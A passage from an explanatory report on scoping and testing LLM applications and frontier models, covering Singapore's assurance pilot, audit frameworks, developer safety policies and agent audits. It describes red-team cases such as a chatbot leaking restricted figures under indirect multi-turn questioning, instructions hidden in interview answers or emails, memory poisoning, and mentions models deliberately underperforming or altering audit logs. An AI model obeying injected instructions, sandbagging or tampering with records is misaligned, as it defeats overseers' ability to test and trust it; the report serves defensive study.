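The organisers describe use-case data as the default choice, but their chart shows that testers used simulation on ten applications and use-case data on nine. They used red-teaming on seven. Many testers combined several approaches, because past records show what users normally ask but contain few attacks.

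The most common difficulty was finding suitable data, which 13 of the 17 pairs reported. Few deployers had usable records, and those that did needed experts to label them. Most tests had only a few hundred cases because deployers and testers had spent much of their time deciding what to test.

A few hundred cases can reveal common failures but not rare ones. In the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, with 99.99 per cent confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. This is too optimistic. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in 10,000 prompts is

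1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000 prompts. The corrected figure strengthens Mohiuddin's main argument, which is that testers cannot rely on brute force and have to look where failures are likely.

### People, rules and automated judges

The organisers report that testers used LLMs to judge the applications' answers in 14 cases and people in 13, although a table in the same report reverses these totals. Many testers used both. Simple rules written in code worked well when the answer had a definite form, such as a date or an amount. Four testers used smaller models, which are cheaper to run.

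An LLM judge can read thousands of conversations and assess qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as tone, but its mistakes can go unnoticed. Leigh Bates of PwC warns in the pilot's report that a judge depends heavily on its instructions and that its reasoning is hard to check. A judge may also favour answers from models in its own family, though PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

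The usual safeguard is calibration. People mark a sample of the answers, the tester compares their marks with the judge's, and the tester rewrites the judge's instructions until the two mostly agree. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers contain a made-up fact. The judge catches 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound answers. It will then flag

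0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or 6.7 per cent of all answers, more than three times the true rate. A tester who knows the judge's two error rates can work back to the true figure. A tester who has not measured them will exaggerate the problem or, with a more lenient judge, understate it.

The sample that people review has to include answers that the judge passed. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), testers attacked a Malaysian customer service chatbot with prompts on cultural, racial and religious topics. Experts reviewed only the high-risk answers with low safety scores. This removes false alarms efficiently, but the experts would not have seen an offensive answer that had scored well.

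### A tool that scores job interviews

Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, sells software that scores candidates' answers to an employer's three most important interview questions. The software shows the scores to hiring managers but not to candidates. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) explains how the testing firm Fairly AI planned its tests around three risks.

To test for bias, Fairly AI invented candidates of different sexes and races, gave them identical answers, and compared their scores using New York's impact ratio, with a threshold of 80 per cent. To test privacy, it reviewed the three questions by hand and scanned the software's summaries and explanations for references to age. To test quality, it wrote good and bad answers and checked that the good ones scored above the average and the bad ones below it. It also compared the software's scores with those of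 another model, GPT-4o-mini. The software's outputs varied from one run to the next, so Fairly AI had to work out how many times to repeat each test.

Neither company published the results, so outsiders can judge only the design. Using identical answers is a good way to find out whether the software marks people down for their stated sex or race, but it cannot show how the software treats the different answers that real people give. ORCAA's audit of HireVue found a gap between ethnic groups that came mainly from very short answers, and this test would have missed it. Fairly AI also did not test the conversion of video to text, which might be less accurate for some accents.

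The quality test is quite easy to pass. Software that gave every good answer 51 points and every bad one 49 would pass, even though a two-point gap would be of little use to a hiring manager. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini shows that the two models score alike, but both could be wrong.

Fairly AI left out security, reasoning that only the employer uses the software. But candidates supply the text that the model reads, and a candidate could include an instruction to award full marks in an answer. Fairly AI would probably have included this risk if its scoping had covered who provides the inputs as well as who sees the outputs.

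### A summary of hospital reports

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on tissue samples. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of any polyps, and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital wanted to use it widely without having a person check every summary.

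The hospital already had an automatic score for the quality of each summary but was not sure that the score matched an expert's judgement. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consultancy, added more detailed checks. Hospital experts had recorded the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports, and SoftServe compared the application's eight facts and its recommendation with theirs. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into a computer program to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts that the application had extracted.

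The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe reported that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when several facts lead to the same advice. For example, a guideline might call for an early return if a patient has either many polyps or one large one. An application that miscounts the polyps but identifies the large one will still give the right advice. A test of the recommendation alone would record a success, but the same miscount could harm a patient with many small polyps.

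Checking each step also helped SoftServe see what to improve. Extracting one fact at a time appeared to be much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. The two teams spent only about 30 hours on the testing. But 100 reports were too few to show how much the hospital's documents varied, and SoftServe mentions testing 1,000 as a possible next step. If the application were 95 per cent accurate, a test on 100 reports would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a test on 1,000 would reduce it to less than 1.5.

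### An assistant for airport passengers

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about topics such as check-in, transit and shops. The airport worried about users' safety and its own reputation, and two firms tested the chatbot in different ways (AI Verify Foundation, *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails*, 2025).

PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and violence. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information, and PRISM Eval counted any score of 3 or more as a failure. It then reported the average number of steps needed to get a bad answer. There is no agreed number of steps that makes a public chatbot safe enough, so the airport judged the results against its own expectations.

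An airport chatbot is more likely to give a traveller the wrong terminal than instructions for a crime. Guardrails AI therefore simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and used three automated judges to look for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. The judge for invented facts split each reply into claims and checked them against the airport's database. Guardrails AI adjusted the judges over three or four rounds to match what the airport wanted, and people then reviewed a sample from every topic.

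Testing for needless refusals is a good idea because a chatbot can avoid every harmful or false statement by refusing to help. The check for invented facts misses errors in the database itself. If the database gives the wrong opening time for a shop and AskMax repeats it, the judge will mark the answer correct. To catch such errors, someone has to check the database against what is actually at the airport.

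The airport published no scores for either set of tests, but it reported changing its priorities halfway through the simulations after seeing recurring patterns in the conversations. Like the review of the hip fracture detector's errors, this let the testers respond to problems they had not ranked highly at the start. Such changes are possible only if the plan leaves time for them.

### The Starter Kit

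Singapore turned the lessons of the pilot into voluntary guidelines. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which reached version 1.0 in January 2026, covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The 2025 draft covered all of these except biased decisions.

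A tester first decides which of the five risks apply, how much testing the application needs, and what thresholds the results should meet. The tester then tests the outputs of the whole application, as a user would see them. If the results are disappointing, the tester examines the components, such as the search of company documents, the filters, or the developer's standing instructions to the model. Finally, the tester compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix.

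IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark, because a diagnostic tool has to be more accurate than a customer enquiry service. Two companies could therefore accept very different error rates and both report that they had followed the guidelines.

IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some common situations but none for biased decisions or data leaks. Fairness depends on which characteristics ought to influence the decision. For example, a lender may consider an applicant's income, but a hospital deciding whom to treat first normally should not consider a patient's. A test for data leaks has to target the confidential data that the application being tested can access, and no public test set contains a company's customer records.

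### What the sandbox has reported

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, began on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI policies. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. Singapore also announced a programme in May 2026 to accredit testing firms. Accreditation could help a deployer find a competent tester, but the deployer would still have to choose the right risks to test for.

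Participants in the sandbox may keep their test results confidential, but some have published them. The AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* describes an internal chatbot that gives managers at City Developments Limited, a property group, information about its business. Each employee may see only certain kinds of data. Knovel Engineering tested seven accounts against four areas of the business, using about 1,000 interactions.

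The chatbot generally refused direct requests for restricted data. But it sometimes confirmed or corrected a restricted figure when the testers first asked several legitimate questions and then approached the subject indirectly. The leak required both a long conversation and indirect wording, so a test made up of single questions would have missed it.

The chatbot also gave inconsistent answers about the average time left on a property's leases, 0.02 years in one case and 0.0177 in another. The second figure rounds to the first, although Knovel Engineering treats the difference as more than rounding. More seriously, the chatbot answered "unknown" to some questions when the figure existed.

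The company fixed the leak and the inconsistent numbers, and both fixes held when Knovel Engineering repeated its tests. However, the chatbot now refused to explain how it reached its answers, although it had explained this properly before. The testers found this only because they repeated the old tests as well as checking the fixes. The work took them about 240 hours, far more than the hospital tests, so many deployers may be tempted to skip the second round.

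### Matching tests to risks in regulated software

In January 2026, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposed a framework for companies that add LLMs to software in fields such as health care and clinical research, where regulators expect evidence that a product works. Repeated testing is central to the framework, which has six risk categories, each with its own tests. The table compares these tests with those in Singapore's Starter Kit.

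| Risk | Starter Kit | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing facts | Questions inside and outside the application's field | Questions with expert answers, and checks that replies match their sources |
| Harmful or unsuitable advice | Attempts to elicit undesirable content, and checks on helpfulness | Requests that the software should refuse, such as asking a help tool for a diagnosis |
| Leaks and weak security | Attempts to elicit sensitive data | Fictitious names and record numbers, placed in the data to see whether they reappear |
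| Unfair treatment | Comparisons between groups, and changes to one characteristic at a time | Paired prompts that differ only in a characteristic such as age, and comparisons between groups |
| Attacks and misuse | Direct attacks, and instructions hidden in material that the application reads | Open-ended attacks, which testers turn into repeatable tests |
| Changes over time | Monitoring and further tests after launch | A fixed set of tests, repeated after each change to the model, its instructions or its documents |

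Zhou applies the framework to an assistant that helps staff use a clinical research platform. The assistant could fail by giving fuller guidance to large academic hospitals than to small community clinics. A New York bias audit would not find this, but a tester who knows the platform's users can ask the same question on behalf of each and compare the replies.

Changes over time deserve their own category because a company may rent its model from a supplier that updates it. The assistant could start giving worse answers even though the company had not changed its own code. Zhou's fixed set of tests would catch this for the questions it contains. Testers also add successful attacks to the set, so every later test can include risks that nobody had named at the start.

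Zhou based the framework on published research and experience with one product, so it is an unproven proposal. It links risks to tests more directly than Article 9 of the AI Act does. But Zhou allows a company to start with the risks that worry it most, and a harm outside the six categories could go untested. For instance, researchers might come to rely on the assistant and stop reading the study's rules themselves.

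### The question the pilot did not put to anyone

In Singapore's pilot, deployers named their own risks and had time to test only some of them. The organisers limited the pilot to technical testing and excluded checks on how a company manages its AI, so nobody had the job of deciding whether a use was acceptable. In SMACTR, the ethics board would decide this before testing. Sixteen of the pilot's 17 applications were already in use, seven of them with a limited group of people, so a refusal would have come late anyway.

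The organisers did not explicitly say why they excluded process checks, but the choice fits their aims. They wanted to establish norms for technical testing, which they considered the neglected part of the work. They believed that generative AI could do a great deal of good if organisations adopted it widely, and that wide adoption would require more reliable applications. They wanted to learn how people design tests, so they did not ask to see the results. Singapore also has a separate checklist for a company's governance of AI, the AI Verify Testing Framework.

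This division of labour is sensible for a pilot lasting a few months, and confidentiality probably made companies more willing to take part. But the division left the choice of risks largely to the organisations that wanted to use the applications. For example, the case study of the interview software records no conversations with job candidates, although a wrong score would harm them. Concerns about disability and religion came up in ORCAA's interviews for the HireVue audit but are missing from Fairly AI's list.

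The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) still asks participants to focus on technical testing rather than process governance, though it suggests considering unfair treatment and a lack of human oversight. One of the newer applications is a chatbot that offers children and young people early emotional support. Testers can measure how often it gives a distressed child a dangerous answer. That measurement doesn't settle whether a child should get this kind of support from a chatbot, which may depend on whether a counsellor is available.

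### Language models that draft the risk list

A language model might suggest some of the risks that deployers overlook. Experts working from such suggestions had already added 79 possible failures to earlier analyses of a radiotherapy planner. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM, presents a more automated approach that starts with a description of the use case and a standard list of 24 AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

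LITMUS turns each risk into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a system that obeys a driver's spoken commands". An LLM splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the system. The software searches the web for evidence on each smaller claim, labels the evidence as supporting or contradicting the claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, LITMUS reports the risk as relevant.

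The researchers tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of a use case and a risk. For 200 of these, they had an LLM rewrite real failures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, as plans for systems that had not yet gone wrong. No database records which risks are irrelevant to a use, so they asked ChatGPT to write the other 120 pairs. They compared LITMUS with a plain LLM, GPT-OSS-120B, using two wordings, one stating that the risk applied and the other that it did not.

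They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported risks that are real, and recall is the share of real risks that the system reports. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With the positive wording, LITMUS reported 229 risks, including 196 of the 200 real ones. Its precision was therefore 0.86 and its recall 0.98, for an F1 score of 0.91.

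| System and wording | Real risks missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 120 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 4 | 33 | 0.91 |
| Plain LLM, "is a risk" | 1 | 32 | 0.92 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Plain LLM, "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 | 0.87 |

The score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the pairs were real risks and a system that called every risk relevant would get 0.77 on the same set. The plain LLM did slightly better than LITMUS on the positive wording. Only the F1 score of LITMUS is insensitive to the wording, though Tirupathi and colleagues conclude this of LITMUS as a whole. When the wording changed, LITMUS missed 23 real risks instead of 4 but raised only a third as many false alarms, and the two changes cancelled out in the F1 score. For an auditor, a missed risk is worse than a false alarm, because it may never get a test, while a false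 alarm takes only a few minutes to discuss.

The best argument for LITMUS is that people can check its sources, because it links to pages it has found. Of the 75 citations examined from the plain LLM, only a third had the title of a real paper or report, and fewer than one in five were correct in every detail. But a real page can still be weak evidence. For software that analyses data from vehicle fleets, LITMUS gave a probability of 0.98 that exposure to toxic content was a risk. It cited a claim that AI training data from public websites probably contains such content, which has little to do with managing vehicles.

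### Why a relevant risk is hard to define

The researchers acknowledge a deeper problem with their test. An incident can prove that a system failed in a certain way, but nothing comparable can prove that a risk is irrelevant. For example, they label unfair discrimination "no risk" for a car that changes lanes only when its sensors report safe distances and speeds. But if the sensors detected motorcycles less reliably than cars, motorcyclists would face more of the danger. Experts would disagree about whether that was unfair or an ordinary engineering fault, but a system that flagged it would lose marks either way.

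Relevance also depends on how remote a harm has to be before someone may ignore it, and on whose harm counts. Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about relevance. Tirupathi and colleagues therefore want LITMUS to supply the evidence and people to make the judgement.

Those people do not always agree either. Three experts reviewed 50 of LITMUS's results, judging whether each risk scenario fitted the use, whether the evidence was relevant, and whether LITMUS had correctly labelled it as supporting or contradicting the claim. On average, two experts agreed 72 per cent of the time, with 87 per cent agreement on the first question but only 62 per cent on the last. They were checking existing results, which is easier than listing risks from nothing. The two hospital teams that made their own lists shared only 17 of their 50 failures.

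The most instructive miss involved Zillow, an American property company that closed its Offers division, which bought and resold homes, after inaccurate price forecasts. LITMUS received an anonymised description of a model that forecasts house prices. It searched for evidence that such a model might not be good enough, found research describing very accurate ones, and rejected the risk. That research may have been sound, but a forecast that is good enough for a curious homeowner can ruin a company that buys thousands of houses based on it. The researchers had told the LLM that wrote the descriptions to include only the AI's tasks, which probably removed the part of the use case that made errors so costly.

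LITMUS also treats a lack of evidence as a reason to reject a risk. This makes it more likely to reject new risks, such as those from several AI systems interacting, which have a much smaller literature than discrimination does. The researchers advise users to read these rejections as gaps in the evidence. An auditor could go further and keep these risks on the list until someone has investigated them.

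Earlier tools were designed to do less. Risk Atlas Nexus, also from IBM, combines several published lists of risks and picks out those that seem to apply to a described use. LITMUS adds evidence for and against each one. Farsight, from 2024, is meant to make people more aware of possible harms while they build a prototype. Language models may be better suited to this task, because an unexpected suggestion can help a developer even if nobody establishes whether it is correct.

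A team would be wise to write its own list of risks before using any tool, because people who begin with 24 ready-made risks may simply work through those. LITMUS also does not estimate how likely or severe each risk is, or whom it would affect. After talking to the people involved, the team can compare its list with the software's and investigate the differences.

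## Models and agents with no single use case

LITMUS, like SMACTR, needs a description of what a system is for, and the maker of a general-purpose model cannot write a complete one. People use the same language model to draft contracts, practise Spanish and ask about chest pains. The maker learns of many uses only after release, and of others never. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, lists this among the obstacles to outside assessment. The group also sees little agreement about which risks matter most.

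Auditors could examine each application separately, divide the work into audits of the company, its model and the applications, or start from a possible harm instead of a use.

### One application at a time

*Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article by ORCAA's staff in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that language models are hard to audit because people use them in so many ways, not because they are technically complex. It proposes auditing the applications rather than the model, one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest and using tools such as ORCAA's Ethical Matrix. Singapore's pilot also tested whole applications.

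The case for auditing a system through its use case is strong, because the harm an error causes depends on how the system is used. An auditor who knows the setting can talk to the people affected, find out what staff do with the output, and ask whether AI should be used for the job at all. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives outside assessors materials for this work, including a chart of who is responsible at each stage, interview questions for those people, and a rubric for grading both the development process and its results.

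Some faults are visible only in the application. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recall a 2019 study of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions could have passed the algorithm, because the fault was in the health systems' choice of what to predict.

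Auditors who work this way can miss harms that build up across many applications. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or one in ten million. If all ten use products built on the same model, and the model makes the same mistakes about the same people, the chance is 20 per cent. An auditor at any one of the employers would measure the same error rate in both cases and could not tell that some applicants had nowhere left to apply.

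Starting with the highest-stakes applications also requires a list of applications to rank, and nobody has a complete one. Some uses arise without any organisation choosing them. An auditor can question a hospital that buys a tool to assess chest pain, but when someone at home asks a general chatbot about chest pain, the only company that could commission an audit is the chatbot's maker, which has thousands of other uses to consider.

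### Three layers of audit

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) accept in *Auditing large language models* that many risks depend on the setting, but they think auditing applications is not enough. They propose that outsiders separately audit the developer, the model and the applications, with each audit supplying information to the others.

| Audit | What the auditors examine | What they pass on |
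|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, records and division of responsibility | The model's intended and forbidden uses, for the auditors of applications |
| Model | Performance, robustness, information security, truthfulness and training data | A report on the model's limitations, for its developer and for companies that build on it |
| Application | Whether the use is legal and ethical, whether it suits the model, and how it affects people | Logs of what happened in use, for the model's developer |

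Take an imaginary tool that writes hospital discharge notes. The model's auditors find that it tends to invent drug doses when a patient's records are incomplete. The tool's auditors therefore test it on incomplete records and check that it leaves the dose blank. Once the tool is in use, its logs show that it also confuses two drugs with similar names, and this is reported to the model's developer. At the next governance audit, the auditors check whether the developer has a working procedure for acting on such reports.

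The proposal keeps a version of SMACTR's ethical review. Auditors first ask whether an application's purpose is acceptable. Mökander and colleagues say an application with an unacceptable purpose should not reach the market, however well the model performs.

Passing logs back could also reveal failures that are too rare for any one application's auditors to notice. If a model makes a dangerous error once in a million answers, a product that gives 50,000 answers a year will produce one about every 20 years. A thousand such products will produce about 50 a year. But someone has to collect and compare the logs, and Mökander and colleagues would make audits compulsory only for developers and their models, and would use application audits more selectively. They also leave open who should do the auditing, listing five possibilities that range from private firms paid by the developer to an international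 agency.

A good result in a model audit may not hold in a particular product. TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats falsehoods, has 817 questions across 38 fields, or about 21 per field. Even if a model answered all 21 questions in one field correctly, its true error rate there could be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Mökander and colleagues concede that a strong overall score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. They also think auditors can say little about unjust discrimination at the model level, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the law.

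### Auditing the whole company

A product can also change while the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives examples such as a relaxed filter, a new tool, or a different rule for choosing which of several models answers a question, any of which could make an earlier test result misleading. The paper also describes how an accurate finding about one part of a company's systems can give a false picture of the whole. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public chatbot and never see an internal model with wider permissions. Or a company might protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could run a copy without the safeguards.

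Brundage and colleagues therefore want outsiders to audit the leading developers as whole companies, including their computing hardware, security and decision-making. They grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditors have to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and they recommend the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, so they have an interest in more auditing, though they are candid about how far current practice falls short.

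Their audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. To check this list, they went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. They found that the list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm.

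This is reasonable evidence that the list covers harms people report as incidents, but not that it covers gradual harms, because a slow change across society may never produce an incident to report. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out such changes, including the loss of skills as people rely on AI for analysis. They limit audits to harms that can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do. An auditor needs some such limit, but the ten employers in the earlier example show that a serious harm can have no single company clearly responsible for it.

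### From a harm scenario to a test

Under their own safety frameworks, AI developers can test a model without listing its uses. The developer imagines a severe harm, works out what a model would need to be able to do to enable it, and tests for that ability. This suits deliberate misuse particularly well, because people who plan to misuse a model will not ask for an audit of their application. It also lets the developer test a model before anyone has built a product with it.

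OpenAI's approach to hacking illustrates each step. The scenario is that someone uses a model to break into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for such dangers, High and Critical. The company will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

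OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. The ability is also Critical if the model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

The tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer to find a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model might reach the High level of cybersecurity risk, and it later placed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level. After preliminary tests of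 Astra, which was still in development, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level.

A model that fails easy hacking exercises probably cannot break into a power station, so a low score is some reassurance, provided the testers tried hard and the model was not underperforming on purpose. A high score is harder to interpret, because the designers of an exercise make sure it has a solution and no security team is watching for the intruder. The threshold concerns real, defended systems, and a score of 76 per cent does not measure how many of those the model could enter. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has to judge that for itself.

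The wording of a threshold matters too. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for hacking vague and notes that it refers to automating attacks. A model might greatly help human hackers well before it could replace them.

### Who chooses the scenarios

In SMACTR, the board that reviews a use includes outsiders, whereas in a safety framework the developer decides which scenarios deserve a threshold. OpenAI, for example, tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, which The Decoder lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

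The ten employers' shared mistakes would probably fail this test. Employers have always turned down good applicants, so the harm is not new, and it is neither immediate nor irreversible. The requirement that a danger be measurable is more of a problem, because the risks that are hardest to measure may be the ones that most need study. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks. OpenAI partly addresses this with a list of research categories, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, for which it says it is developing scenarios and tests.

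A developer can also remove a scenario from its framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This may well suit a harm that depends on who is persuading whom and why, but no persuasion score can now trigger the framework's restrictions on release.

Other companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy set capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls substantially updated. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve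 the reviewers Anthropic chooses. These reviewers can challenge the reasoning in a report, but Anthropic still writes the policy.

The best defence of narrow frameworks is that a rule strong enough to stop a release needs clear and fairly rare triggers. If any harm could trigger it, the company would either never release anything or learn to ignore the rule. That is a good reason to keep the list of triggers short, but not to let the developer write it alone. Law already has some influence. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. But laws have gaps too. Brundage and colleagues found that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and that the EU's code of practice covers them only partly.

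### Outside assessment in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company would set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

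An auditor hired on these terms starts from the company's controls. Checking whether those controls work will not reveal a harm the company has no control for, unless the auditor may also ask what is missing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not say who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, and warns that customers could mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but HireVue's press release about its audit shows that the worry is realistic.

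Several bills would give outside assessors a legal role. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill that OpenAI supports, would place them inside the leading AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A discussion draft from June 2026 would require organisations that verify AI systems to hold a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). A New York bill introduced in July (New York State Assembly, 2026) concerns outside checks on whether developers comply with the state's transparency and safety rules.

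California has gone furthest, passing a law in September 2026 on what it calls independent verification organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft named the risks that certifiers had to address, including cyberattacks, weapons and malign persuasion. Under that draft, courts would also have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Lawmakers dropped both provisions. The state has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying suitable metrics, and it must convene working groups to help identify standards. Assessors may therefore have more say over the tests than they do under the companies' own frameworks, but nobody yet knows which risks they will choose to assess.

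An accompanying law creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. California has also considered audits of a single use of AI. Bills on companion chatbots, which Steptoe (2026) lists as having passed the Assembly and the Senate in May, would require independent audits and a yearly assessment of risks to children. An auditor of such a chatbot would know from the start to check for harm to children.

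The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed scheme could do harm. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says such a scheme could easily overlook the most consequential ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as apparently too narrow to change what employers do. CDT has also noted that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

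This criticism applies to scenario-based testing in particular. Even if a developer shows that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, a landlord could still use that model to turn away tenants unfairly. Defenders of the industry's proposals can fairly reply that a catastrophe would be far worse and that other laws already forbid discrimination. But those laws are hard to enforce if nobody tests the landlord's software. Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. Miranda Bogen, who directs the group's AI Governance Lab, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

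### Scoping an agent by what it can do

An AI agent uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system to carry out tasks. Its stated purpose may reveal little about the harm it could do. Two agents might both be described as helping with customer complaints, even though one can only look up orders and the other can also pay out money. An auditor therefore needs a list of each agent's permissions as well as a description of its use.

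*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) presents a prototype that helps with this list. This customised chatbot reads an agent's description, evidence of its settings, examples of its tasks and, if available, records of past runs. It then identifies the agent's dependencies, including any its maker did not declare, and lists what must be in place before the agent is ready for use. The researchers designed it not to claim knowledge of settings or permissions it had not been shown. This reduces unsupported claims, but the audit could still miss an undisclosed permission. They tested the prototype on written scenarios, so its value for agents in actual use is unproven.

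The table shows how an auditor might turn permissions into tests for an imaginary agent that handles complaints at an online shop.

| Permission | Possible harm | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Read customers' emails | The agent obeys an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a complaint | The tester hides a harmless instruction in an email and watches for the agent to follow it |
| Issue refunds | The agent pays for the same order more than once | The tester complains about one order repeatedly, in different words |
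| Send emails | The agent reveals one customer's address to another | The tester asks about an invented customer from someone else's account |
| Remember past conversations | A false claim made today affects a decision next month | The tester plants a false claim, then starts a new conversation |

An auditor needs to test permissions in combination as well as individually. Permission to read private records and permission to send emails may each be safe alone, but an agent with both could leak the records. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs of tools, so adding a sixth tool raises the number of pairs to examine from 10 to 15, not counting sequences of three or more tools.

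Long tasks also weaken the link between a model's test score and an agent's reliability. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 20 steps without a mistake is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82 per cent. Whether the other 18 per cent matters depends on the agent's permissions and on whether it notices its own errors. A mistaken search wastes a moment, but a deleted file may be gone for good.

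After something goes wrong, an auditor has to reconstruct what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible finding. If a shop's agent paid a wrongful refund, the auditor would need to recover the action, know the circumstances in which the agent took it, compare it with a stated policy, trace who or what was responsible, and trust that nobody had altered the record. Scoping therefore matters even for an audit after the fact, because if the shop never wrote down when the agent may pay refunds, the auditor can describe the payment but has no rule to judge it by.

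The record may be weak evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the logs usually come from the system under audit, and that the agent, its supplier or the company hosting it could change them. An auditor of the online shop could compare the agent's log with the bank's record of refunds, which the agent cannot edit. The same paper warns that an AI agent used as an auditor, even one belonging to an independent firm, may run on the computers of the company it is checking or follow instructions hidden in the material it reads.

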